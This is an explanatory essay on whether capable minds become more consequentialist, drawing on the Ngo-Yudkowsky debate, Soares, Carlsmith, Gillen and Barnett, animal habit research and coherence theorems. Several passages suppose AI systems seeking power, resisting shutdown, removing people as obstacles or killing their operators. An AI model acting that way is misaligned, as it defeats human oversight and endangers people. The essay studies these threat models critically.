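# Do More Capable Minds Become More Consequentialist?

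## What the claim says and what consequentialist means

Consequentialist cognition means choosing an action because of the outcome one predicts it will have. Everyone does this, as when a traveller goes to the airport to be in Oxford tomorrow. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that minds become more consequentialist as they become more capable, so that a very capable AI system would forcefully pursue particular outcomes, overriding human control if necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a leading defender of this view, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo contested it in their published conversations. Other critics point to experts, clever people and language models that seem to act largely from habit, rules or character. The good habits that developers train into today's models may go on working as systems improve,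 but if planning takes over, they may offer little protection.

### Four requirements

Yudkowsky set out the term in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The summary on Arbital lists four requirements. A consequentialist has to:

- predict, or at least guess, what different actions would lead to;
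- rank those outcomes from worst to best;
- search for actions that it predicts will lead to high-ranked outcomes;
- output those actions.

A system that lacks any one of these is not consequentialist in this sense. A weather model predicts outcomes but doesn't rank them. A man who knows which letter would save a friendship but never sends it has predicted and ranked the outcomes without acting on them.

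A ranking is enough only where each action has one sure outcome. Under uncertainty, Yudkowsky notes, a coherent chooser needs a utility function: a number for each outcome that records how much better it is than the others. Suppose the traveller would most like to arrive on Tuesday, would accept Wednesday, and least wants not to arrive at all. That ranking cannot settle the choice between a train certain to arrive on Wednesday and a flight with a 70 percent chance of Tuesday and a 30 percent chance of never. With utilities of 10, 8 and 0, the flight is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the train 8, so she takes the train. If Wednesday is worth only 5 to her, she flies. In general the value of an action *a* is

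$$V(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *P* is the probability of each outcome *o* given the action, and *U* is the outcome's utility.

Consequentialism in this sense doesn't require much intelligence. Yudkowsky counts a chess program that searches ahead as a consequentialist, though only about chess. People are consequentialists across domains. Someone can work out that winning a tournament would bring prize money, that the money would pay for a rental car, and that the car would get them to the supermarket for milk. So the dispute is about how much of a mind's behavior comes from this kind of process, and how much of the world the process covers.

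### The moral theory of the same name

In ethics, the same word names a doctrine about right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry defines it as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. Its best-known form holds that whether an act is right depends only on the consequences of the act or of something connected with it, such as the person's motive.

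That is a standard for judging acts, and most philosophers who accept it do not offer it as a method for making decisions. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, the classic utilitarians, all denied that people should calculate consequences before every act. The entry compares people making moral decisions to golfers, who need not work out the physical forces on the ball, and to investors, who judge a stock by its total return but may do best by buying an index fund without forecasting returns. A utilitarian may therefore live almost entirely by rules of thumb. Yudkowsky's sense of the word does not require any moral views, so even a burglar who has none may be an excellent consequentialist in that sense.

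### Pseudoconsequentialism

Behaviour can reliably reach outcomes without anything predicting them. Yudkowsky calls this pseudoconsequentialism, and his main example is natural selection. It is roughly true that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but no step of evolution involved predicting this. Spiders with useful webs left more descendants over millions of years, and the result looks much like purposeful design.

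His other example is a program that learns to play the video game Pong by reinforcement, meaning that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. The program may have no model of what will happen if it moves the paddle, and may only be repeating what won last time. As long as the game stays the same, an observer can still fairly say that the program moves the paddle as it does because that will win.

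The difference shows when the world changes. Natural selection has no model of the world, so it did not adjust at once when humans began to use birth control. Human DNA is still the product of an environment without contraceptives. Similarly, if the designers of Pong reversed the scoring so that a missed ball earned the point, a planner that learned of the new rule would start missing immediately, while a program that repeats old winning moves would have to lose many points first.

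One process can also give rise to the other. Natural selection forecasts nothing, and it eventually produced people, who do.

### Ability, reliance and exclusivity

The claim that capable minds become more consequentialist runs together several statements of increasing strength.

- **Ability claim:** more capable minds are better at predicting consequences and planning with them.
- **Reliance claim:** more capable minds let such planning govern a larger share of what they do.
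- **Exclusivity claim:** more capable minds come to care only about outcomes, so that rules, habits and character stop constraining them.

A person can get better at planning without planning more often. A woman who has driven in the same city for ten years has become far better at working out routes, and can say which bridge to take on a wet Friday when the ring road is shut. But most evenings she takes her usual road home while thinking about something else, and if she moves house she may well turn off toward her old address. Drummond and Niv (2024) use this mistake to illustrate habit in people in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*.

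If she starts computing the best route before every trip, her reliance on planning grows too. But she still stops at a red light on an empty road, even though she knows that driving through would get her home sooner and harm nobody. She stops because the light is red, so the exclusivity claim is false of her.

Someone may object that she merely prefers outcomes in which she has run no red lights. But any choice can be described this way, so the exclusivity claim would then rule nothing out. Some philosophers have similarly argued that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a version of consequentialism, in which case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the label would mean little. The exclusivity claim has content only if "outcome" means the state of affairs that an action leads to, as distinct from the action itself.

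### Which claims the worry about catastrophe needs

In a 2025 essay, the second in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the worry that an AI system would seek power that nobody meant it to have. The system would do this because power is useful for a very wide range of goals. This reasoning is called instrumental convergence.

Carlsmith argues that the story works only if the system can search over plans, choose between them and execute them. Its behaviour in the case at hand must also come from planning, since a system that can plan may not always do so. A language model (a system that learns from text to produce text) may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects. Carlsmith adds that the system must stick to its plan, consider options that involve seizing power, and care about outcomes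 far enough in the future for that power to be useful.

Carlsmith requires only that "some component" of the system's motivation aims at outcomes; its other motives still affect what it does. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million and living on the run. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure. If the exclusivity claim were true of her, her objection to lying and stealing in themselves would not count, and she would be more likely to attempt the theft.

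Carlsmith thinks such inhibitions matter much less in one extreme scenario, where a system could take over the world easily and in many different ways, because it could probably find a way that breaks none of its rules. Even then, he suspects that prohibitions on lying, manipulation and hacking might rule out most of those ways, if developers had good control over what the system is averse to.

The worry therefore requires that a system be able to plan, and that planning govern what it does when it has a chance to gain power, which may be a small share of everything it does. Greater capability need not produce this reliance on planning by itself. Carlsmith expects it largely because companies want AI workers that can plan and finish long projects, and so will build them. Yudkowsky sets a lower threshold. He writes that reasoning about strategies such as resisting shutdown relies on "at least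 pseudoconsequentialism", so on his account a system that had only been repeating behaviour that reward once favoured might also cause trouble.

### The outcome-revaluation test

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used an experiment to tell planning from habit in animals. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, separately from any lever pressing, the experimenter gives it pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections but on different days, and they keep their taste for the pellets. Finally, all the rats get the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing. If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, they had been pressing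 to get the pellets, and psychologists call the pressing goal-directed. If both groups press equally, the pressing was a habit.

The logic is easier to see with numbers. Let a pellet be worth 10 to the rat, let every press produce one, and let anything else the rat could be doing be worth 1. A rat that works by habit can get by with a single stored value for pressing, which it adjusts after each press:

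new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward received − old value)

The stored value starts at 0 and rises to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9, reaching 9.9 after twenty presses. This is called model-free learning because it uses no model of the world. A model-based rat stores two separate facts, that pressing produces a pellet and that a pellet is worth 10. When it has to choose, it multiplies the probability of a pellet by the pellet's value: 1 × 10 = 10. The same calculation works when the outcome is less certain. In an example from *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, an action has a 40 percent chance of leading to a state worth 10, which adds 4 to the action's value.

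Now the illness makes the pellet worth −5.

| | Stored value of pressing | Value recomputed from a model | Value of doing something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet still liked | 9.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Pellet now disliked | 9.9 | −5 | 1 |

The model-based rat stops pressing the lever, while the habitual rat carries on. The habitual rat's stored value for pressing has not changed, because the rat has not pressed the lever since the pellet became unpleasant. It also can't correct the value by thinking. As Drummond and Niv explain, a stored value is a single sum of all expected future reward, with no record of the parts.

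The experimenter withholds food during the test so that the habitual rat can't learn from eating pellets it now finds unpleasant. If each press delivered a pellet, the rat's stored value would fall from 9.9 through 6.9, 4.5, 2.6 and 1.1 to −0.1, and after five presses it would stop like the planner. Without pellets the stored value still falls, to 7.9 and then 6.3, but it falls in the same way for the control rats, so any difference between the groups must come from what the pellet is now worth to them.

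Real rats do both. Drummond and Niv report that rats press less when the food loses its appeal after moderate training (for example, four daily sessions), but keep pressing after extensive training (fifteen sessions). Repetition is only part of the explanation. Bouton and his colleagues found that pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 pairings of response and food in one procedure, although another procedure can produce a habit in about 360. Predictability seemed to matter. Rats that earned a pellet every time a tone sounded formed a habit, while the pressing of rats that earned one on only half the tones stayed goal-directed.

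A rat can act from both habit and planning within a single minute. In an experiment by Bernard Balleine and colleagues, which Drummond and Niv recount, hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were tested on a full stomach, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Habit controlled the lever press, while planning controlled the chain pull, the step closer to the food. Bouton also found that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed behaviour after a habit has formed, so the ability to act for the outcome had survived the habit. An animal can therefore have this ability without relying on it, and whether it does rely on it depends on the action and the situation.

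One weakness of the test is that continued pressing does not, on its own, rule out that the rat is confused or has forgotten what the lever produces.

### Why success cannot tell planning from habit

In the top row of the table, where nothing has changed, both rats press and both get fed. Drummond and Niv point out that choosing by stored values is optimal once learning has converged, so either method would produce a perfect score on a familiar task. The two methods give different results when the agent knows about a change but has not yet acted under it. If a driver hears on the radio that her usual road is closed, planning lets her take another, whereas the stored value of her usual turn stays the same until she has sat in the queue.

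It is also not obvious which method a more capable mind should favour. Planning is slow and takes a lot of computation, and its errors accumulate with each step ahead. Stored values take little computation to use but long experience to acquire. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system's estimate is less uncertain. If other minds work similarly, a better model of the world would favour planning, while more practice would favour habit. A system that becomes more capable through training may well gain both a better model and more practice.

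### Capability, coherence and goal-directedness

Capability is how well a system performs across a range of difficult tasks, regardless of how it does so. Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of preferences. A diner who pays to swap soup for salad and then, with nothing else changed, pays again to swap back is to that extent incoherent. Researchers measure coherence in quite different ways, so a finding about it means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. Carlsmith's condition that a system must stick to its plans is narrower than coherence, since it concerns only whether the system carries out what it has already chosen.

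In research on language models, goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a test of this. It used subtasks to estimate each model's abilities, then measured how fully the model used them in a larger task that required them together. Most models were not fully goal-directed. The subtask estimates are essential because a model that fails the larger task may simply lack the skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same difficulty. It also examines the model's internal activations for signs of beliefs about its surroundings and of multi-step plans, which is one way to get evidence that task success can't provide.

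Psychologists call a rat's lever pressing goal-directed if it depends on how much the rat currently values the food pellet, whereas AI researchers call a language model goal-directed if it makes full use of its skills. A system with very good habits could therefore count as goal-directed under the second definition but not the first.

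## The argument from long and difficult tasks

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the dangers of very capable AI on a Discord server, with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as moderator. Much of the dispute turned on one argument. Some tasks are so hard that almost any sequence of actions fails at them, so anything that succeeds must be steering toward the outcome. Yudkowsky, Soares and later writers have given different versions of it, but the premises are roughly these:

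1. Only a tiny fraction of possible plans would achieve a hard outcome.
2. Obstacles will come up along the way that nobody could have listed beforehand.
3. A system that succeeds reliably must therefore keep adjusting its actions so that they still lead to the outcome.
4. Training is more likely to produce one general skill at doing this than a separate solution for every problem.
5. A system with the general skill can use it to reach other outcomes, and to get around people who are in the way.

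### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo doubted that intelligence and the pursuit of goals are so closely linked. He thought people might build AI systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. A system that had learned mainly to make predictions would lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals.

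Yudkowsky replied that a system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thinks proving theorems, designing machines and manipulating people also have a lot in common, though this is harder to see. Each involves searching for something to do or write that will lead to a high-scoring result. A hard problem contains many smaller problems, and he expects training to find one set of patterns that helps with all of them before it finds a separate solution for each.

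Yudkowsky's evidence came largely from human history. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip flint handaxes and outwit one another, and the same kind of brain later built nuclear power plants. People can design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" comparable to the visual cortex. He also mentioned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had argued to him that AI developers would need to train systems separately for many domains, but GPT-3 generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had predicted.

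The comparison with cars supports only part of the conclusion. Yudkowsky himself says that developers might aim for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. A chauffeur who has only driven the red car could also drive the blue one, but may never do so. Shared patterns are therefore good evidence that a system will have an ability, but they don't show what it will use that ability for.

Ngo also thought that humans were a misleading example. The human genome is too small to pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, and this favoured brains that could cope with new tasks. Our ancestors also spent their days trying to survive, whereas an AI system might spend its training on mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed that both facts had made people more agentic. Ngo concluded that an AI system might lack skills that its training had never rewarded.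 He imagined an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well about the results, but if someone ran it for a month it would forget what it was doing, because its training hadn't rewarded long-term memory.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was Transformer-XL, an earlier language model. As he remembered it, the designers trained it on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000. Ngo said a tenfold increase did not surprise him, and a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. This part of the disagreement is about how far skills extend beyond the conditions in which a system learned them, a question researchers can answer with experiments.

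The two were closer on mathematics. Ngo expected that an AI system could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky pointed out that human mathematicians constantly pursue goals, such as proving smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But he accepted that a system with a huge store of shallow patterns and a deep search might prove a famous conjecture, in machine-checkable form, without being agentic. He thought science would be harder to separate from agency, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and then plan an experiment whose consequences would distinguish between them.

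### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky also made a more radical claim, that the danger doesn't depend on there being a mind. He asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever outputs will in fact result in more paperclips. Ngo connected this with the outcome pump, a device from Yudkowsky's earlier writing that selects a future in which some outcome has occurred. The time machine has no desires and makes no forecasts, but if there would be more paperclips with its builders dead, it will output whatever leads to their deaths. Yudkowsky got the idea while writing a story about a time loop that kills the people who built the time machine, because they would otherwise have shut it off.

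He concluded that "the work you're trying to do" is consequentialist, whatever does it. A plan that would cure a disease describes a path through time to a particular outcome, whether it came from a person, a program or a time machine. In his notes on the conversation, Soares gave the example of a start-up plan that would make its founder rich almost every time. To work that reliably, the plan would need instructions for dealing with competitors and setbacks and getting back on course whatever happened. Soares finds such a plan frightening even if nothing like an agent wrote it, because its ability to stay on course doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good.

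The outcome pump is a useful answer to anyone who thinks a machine without feelings or ambitions must be safe, but it also changes what "consequentialist" means. The pump is a time machine that does not predict or rank anything, so it fails Arbital's requirements. If it counts as a consequentialist anyway, then capable systems do consequentialist work almost by definition, which does not show how much of their behaviour comes from planning.

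Yudkowsky's remarks about cats show the same shift. He calls a cat a "baby consequentialist" because it can catch a mouse from many starting positions. But he thinks much of its skill lies in bits of brain that earlier successes and failures have adjusted, with no obvious search at the time. Such skill is largely pseudoconsequentialism, which is enough for his purposes but not for predicting what a system will do after its circumstances change.

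### The hypothetical planner

Ngo then described a system that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. He argued that this system reasons about consequences without being a consequentialist. In his view, a consequentialist also uses its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve its goals.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was possible and might be somewhat safer. However, its user could describe the real world to it and call that hypothetical. The planner would be unchanged, but its plan would now work in reality. Soares said that the planner would still only be describing a plan, while the system people fear would carry the plan out. Yudkowsky answered that a single line of code could connect describing the plan to carrying it out.

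Ngo also asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99 percent of its time on the problem itself and 1 percent on how to manipulate the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system was designing molecular machines, 1 percent of its thought would be enough to work out how to kill its operators. He thought the danger depended on how much work went into the plan. He could write a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", and it would be perfectly safe because no thought had gone into the advice.

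Yudkowsky is right that turning a planner into an agent may take only a small change, but someone has to make that change. A planner that does nothing until a person gives it a problem is dangerous in much the way explosives are, and the obvious precaution is to control who uses it and for what. That precaution would fail if the system had goals of its own. Yudkowsky suspects that it might, because a developer who trained a system on hypothetical problems would not necessarily get one whose goals concerned only hypothetical problems. The thought experiment can't settle what training would produce.

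### Obstacles and wanting

By 2023 language models had become much more capable, but some people said the models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted agent-like AI would admit their mistake. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He argued that the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

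Soares was using "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. People wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves.

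Long projects in the real world run into surprises. A system that pursues something new after every surprise will rarely reach its original target. So a system that does well on long projects has to be good at getting back to its target. Soares says this seems almost tautological to him.

An invented calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step has a probability *p* of presenting an obstacle, and the system recovers from a fraction *r* of obstacles. If one unrecovered obstacle ruins the whole task and the obstacles are independent of each other, the probability of success is

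$$\bigl(1-p(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With a 5 percent chance of an obstacle at each step, the results are:

| Steps in the task | Never recovers | Recovers from 90% of obstacles | Recovers from 99% of obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

On a ten-step task, the system that never recovers from obstacles still succeeds more often than not. On a hundred steps it almost always fails, while a system that recovers from nine obstacles in ten usually succeeds. On a thousand steps, even the second system almost always fails.

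Under the same formula, a system that never recovers from an obstacle but meets one at only one step in 200 would also finish the hundred-step task 61 percent of the time. Obstacles may be rare because the task is familiar, as when a baker makes the same loaf every morning, or because a human assistant clears them away. Success on a long task is therefore evidence of steering only if the task is unfamiliar and the system has had little help.

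Even then, a system might recover by habit. Someone who finds the front door locked may go round to the side without thinking, because that has worked before. Soares's test changes the obstacles but not the value of the outcome, whereas psychologists testing rats changed the value of the food. An animal or a program with a large stock of learned responses could pass his test and still keep pursuing something it no longer had any reason to want.

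Soares's second claim, for which he says he offers even less argument, is that a system that seems to have learned the right targets in training may be pursuing a mix of other things that happened to coincide with them. If people later notice this and try to shut the system down, they will be one more obstacle to it, and it will be very good at removing obstacles. This follows only if the system still has its target when people intervene and treats being stopped as a failure to reach it.

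### Gillen and Barnett on scientific research

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett developed the argument further in a 2024 report. They considered AI systems that could do original science on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows the steps to curing cancer, so people have to specify the task by its outcome. The obstacles also vary, so habits might not be enough to overcome them. A researcher may lack a skill, run short of some resource, or get a result that makes the next six months of the plan pointless.

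Gillen and Barnett argue that a system could not efficiently prepare a response to every obstacle in advance. Training could in principle produce all of these responses, but each takes some computation to work out, and there are far too many possible obstacles. The system would need less computation if it kept track of the outcome it was aiming for and worked out a response when it met a particular obstacle. Stored responses would also be no help with a kind of obstacle that had never come up in training.

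Soares had made a related point about plans written out in advance. No chess program can list all its moves at the start of a game, because it would need a reply to everything the opponent might do. In another invented case, if each of 100 steps could turn out in two ways, a complete plan would need 2^100 branches, or about a million trillion trillion. So the planner has to keep running and choose again as results come in.

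Gillen and Barnett also give a definition of a goal that concerns only outcomes:

$$I(a;g\mid s)\le\varepsilon$$

Here *a* is what the system does early on, *s* is the later state of the world, *g* is the goal, and *ε* is a small number. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by learning another. The formula means that once you know how the world has turned out, also knowing what the system did barely helps you judge whether it achieved its goal. "Produce a chocolate cake by six o'clock" meets this condition, but "Follow this recipe exactly" doesn't, because someone looking at the finished cake can't tell whether the cook followed the recipe. The formula gives a precise version of the distinction between outcomes and actions that the exclusivity claim depends on.

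Gillen and Barnett expect capable systems to be "approximately" consequentialist, and allow that they may also have constraints on how they act, such as always being kind. They treat robustness as a matter of degree; a walking robot, for example, may regain its balance after a gentle push but be unable to recover from a fall. They expect research systems to be robust enough to do difficult science, which may require much less than perfect planning.

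One critic compared research with chess. A chess program can pick excellent moves without doing anything to stop its owner from turning it off, because it evaluates only consequences inside the game. A research system might likewise aim for high scientific quality and ignore how its work affects the world. One of the report's authors answered that it would be extremely hard to limit a system capable of science in this way. The comparison seems stronger for pure mathematics than for laboratory science, where experiments are themselves actions in the world and an AI system may have to plan around people, equipment and money.

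### Answering the question without wanting the outcome

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a system may be very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. The test is to ask it the same question about Y. If it does just as well with Y, it is skilled at working out which actions lead to which outcomes and does not want X in particular. This test is closer to the outcome-revaluation test in rats than Soares's definition is.

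Christiano pointed out that AI agents built from language models were already adjusting to obstacles in 2023. He didn't think this was the kind of wanting that people disagreed about. If a user can give an agent a new goal by changing the prompt, the user controls what it wants, and arguments about catastrophe depend on people lacking that control. One of Soares's defenders responded that the post's title only says that ability on long tasks goes with wanting, and that whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question. That is a fair reading of the title, but when Soares describes people as obstacles to be removed, he is talking about wants that people have failed to control. The link between long tasks and recovering from obstacles does not establish that systems will have such wants.

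Christiano thinks more capable systems are likely to want things, because a system that gets high reward in many different situations may come to want reward itself, or something that reliably accompanies it. He thinks this tendency grows with competence in general and has no special connection with long tasks. If so, researchers can get some evidence from each new language model without waiting for systems that can run year-long projects.

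Another commenter described a way to get long projects done without long-term wants. An AI system works on a six-month project, and every hour a person rates its latest actions by how helpful they seem. The system may then want only a good rating for the current hour. Companies finish long projects in a similar way, with employees who each try to satisfy a manager. Someone objected that those employees do want something. The commenter agreed but thought the danger depends on how far into the future the wants extend, which is also one of Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking. It is unclear how well such a system would perform, because the person rating it may give a poor rating to an action that would have helped in month five. A developer who trained on final results would avoid that mistake, but at great expense.

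A different commenter gave a 70 percent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85 percent confident that systems about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. He admitted he did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept, and another participant said that this was almost the whole disagreement. A novel may be a poor test of steering because, as Christiano suggested, a writer can decide what will happen and then add the foreshadowing. A model that works this way encounters few of the surprises that Soares's argument is about.

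The post was later considered for a collection of the best posts of 2023, and one reviewer voted against it, though he thought its main point was correct. The same fact, that language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, disappoints investors and relieves people worried about AI. The reviewer then listed three reasons why disaster might not follow. A system could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and could choose integrity when the two conflict. Its desire to finish could be built so that betraying people would not look attractive even in unfamiliar situations. Or people could decide not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, and keep humans involved instead. He thought each of these would be difficult. All three are compatible with Soares's account of how long tasks get done.

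### Which claims the argument supports

The argument strongly supports the ability claim. A system that can complete long, unfamiliar projects with little help must be able to tell, at least roughly, which actions will still let it finish, because it will eventually meet problems that even a large stock of old solutions doesn't cover.

The argument supports the reliance claim for the difficult parts of long projects. A biologist looking for a new drug has to plan her experiments, but she may pipette, file her notes and greet her colleagues from habit, which leaves her more time to think about the experiments. The premises tie planning to how hard and unfamiliar a task is, not directly to how capable the mind is. A more capable system may need less planning on any given task because it has already learned what to do. Reliance on planning would grow with capability mainly if people gave more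 capable systems harder work, which they have obvious commercial reasons to do.

None of the premises establishes the exclusivity claim. Soares writes that a system can be partly goal-oriented without being maximally so, and Gillen and Barnett leave room for constraints. A builder can be very good at dealing with late deliveries and bad weather and still refuse to bribe the inspector. Yudkowsky argues separately that rulebooks are a poor substitute for planning, but a person who plans can also follow rules.

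### What language models have done since

The clearest test of what Ngo and Yudkowsky expected has come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Lean specialists certified it the next day.

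Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge chose which avenues to explore, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Claude did more as time went on, and by the end it was far ahead of him. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of the proof.

This fits Ngo's expectation that AI could become extremely good at proving theorems without pursuing goals in the world. One reader of Gillen and Barnett's report made a similar point against them. They had listed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of the science they considered dangerous, but as far as the reader could tell, the AI systems behind the Riemann proof had behaved well and had not attempted anything like a takeover. The result is not very surprising on Yudkowsky's view, though, because he had singled out machine-checkable proofs as the most likely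 exception to it. Alpöge also supplied some of the long-term direction himself.

Soares could even count the proof in his favour. Six weeks of mathematics must have included many failed approaches, and someone or something had to keep returning to the theorem after each one. If Claude did much of this, then it wanted the proof in the behaviourist sense. Christiano would ask whether Claude would have worked as hard on a different theorem if Alpöge had named one, and it presumably would have. The obstacles were also mathematical, and working around a failed lemma tells us little about how a system would treat a person trying to turn it off.

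Ngo said in 2021 that he would be much less optimistic if language models needed training on tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments before they could reason. Models learned to reason well enough to be useful by predicting text, but developers then added a great deal of reinforcement on hard problems and long tasks. In 2023, one of Soares's critics thought language-model agents were fairly safe because their persistence came from imitating people and from instructions that engineers had written, but he said this reassurance would no longer hold if most of their power came from reinforcement.

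## What theorems about coherent choice and world models show

Some defenders of the view that capable minds become more consequentialist also cite theorems about coherence, according to which an agent whose preferences don't fit together can end up paying money and getting nothing in return. Newer theorems about prediction show that an agent that can reach many different goals that each take many steps must have learned a good deal about how its surroundings work.

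### The money pump

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote early papers on self-improving AI, gave an example of circular preferences that Yudkowsky retells in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A woman prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. She is in San Francisco with $100, a taxi between any two of the cities costs $1, and each move is worth more than $1 to her. She rides to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco, which leaves her with $97. Her preferences haven't changed, so she keeps repeating the trip, and after 33 laps she has $1.

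This is a money pump. The woman followed what decision theorists call a dominated strategy, because staying at home was better in one respect she cares about and worse in none. No set of numbers can represent her preferences, because San Francisco's number would have to be higher than San Jose's, San Jose's higher than Berkeley's, and Berkeley's higher than San Francisco's. She would stop going round if she reversed any one of the three preferences, but the argument doesn't show which one she should reverse.

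The same thing can happen with less obvious trades. Yudkowsky's Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 1 orange and only 5 apples, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less. Yudkowsky argues that whenever someone's trades fit no consistent set of prices, a different set of trades would have left them with more of at least one good and no less of any other.

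Yudkowsky also imagines a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more lives with the same money. Once he can't save more lives by reallocating the budget, he spends as if he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant and never thinks of one. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the argument concerns the administrator's outward choices and establishes nothing about the numbers in his head.

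### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best-known theorem in this area is the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four assumptions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
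- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris would rather toss a coin between Rome and staying at home than between Paris and staying at home.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

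An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *U* such that, for any lotteries X and Y,

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,U(o)\ \ge\ \sum_o P_Y(o)\,U(o)$$

The symbol on the left means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and *P* with a subscript is the probability of outcome *o* under the lottery in the subscript. The traveller with utilities of 10 for arriving on Tuesday, 8 for Wednesday and 0 for never arriving would be indifferent between arriving on Wednesday for certain and an 80 percent chance of arriving on Tuesday with a 20 percent chance of never arriving. Doubling all her utilities, or adding 5 to each, would not change any of her choices.

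The theorem does not imply that any agent will meet the four conditions, and it does not concern exploitation. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* separates results like this one, which map consistent choices onto a mathematical structure, from results showing that agents without such consistency would follow dominated strategies. The theorem also applies regardless of how an agent chooses, whether it multiplies probabilities by utilities or makes the same choices by instinct.

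### Why capable agents might become coherent

Omohundro tried to connect the two kinds of result. In a 2007 paper he claimed to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem from the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning ways for a system to lose resources and get nothing in return. A system that could improve itself would have an obvious reason to remove them.

Yudkowsky made a similar case from a wider range of examples. In one about belief, a man thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails. He should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails. If he buys both, he has paid $1.30 for a certain $1. Yudkowsky thought that all these arguments pointed toward an agent with consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. He accepted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation.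 But people might be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine far more capable than they are, much as a beginner can't find the errors in a grandmaster's game. They might then do best to treat the machine as coherent.

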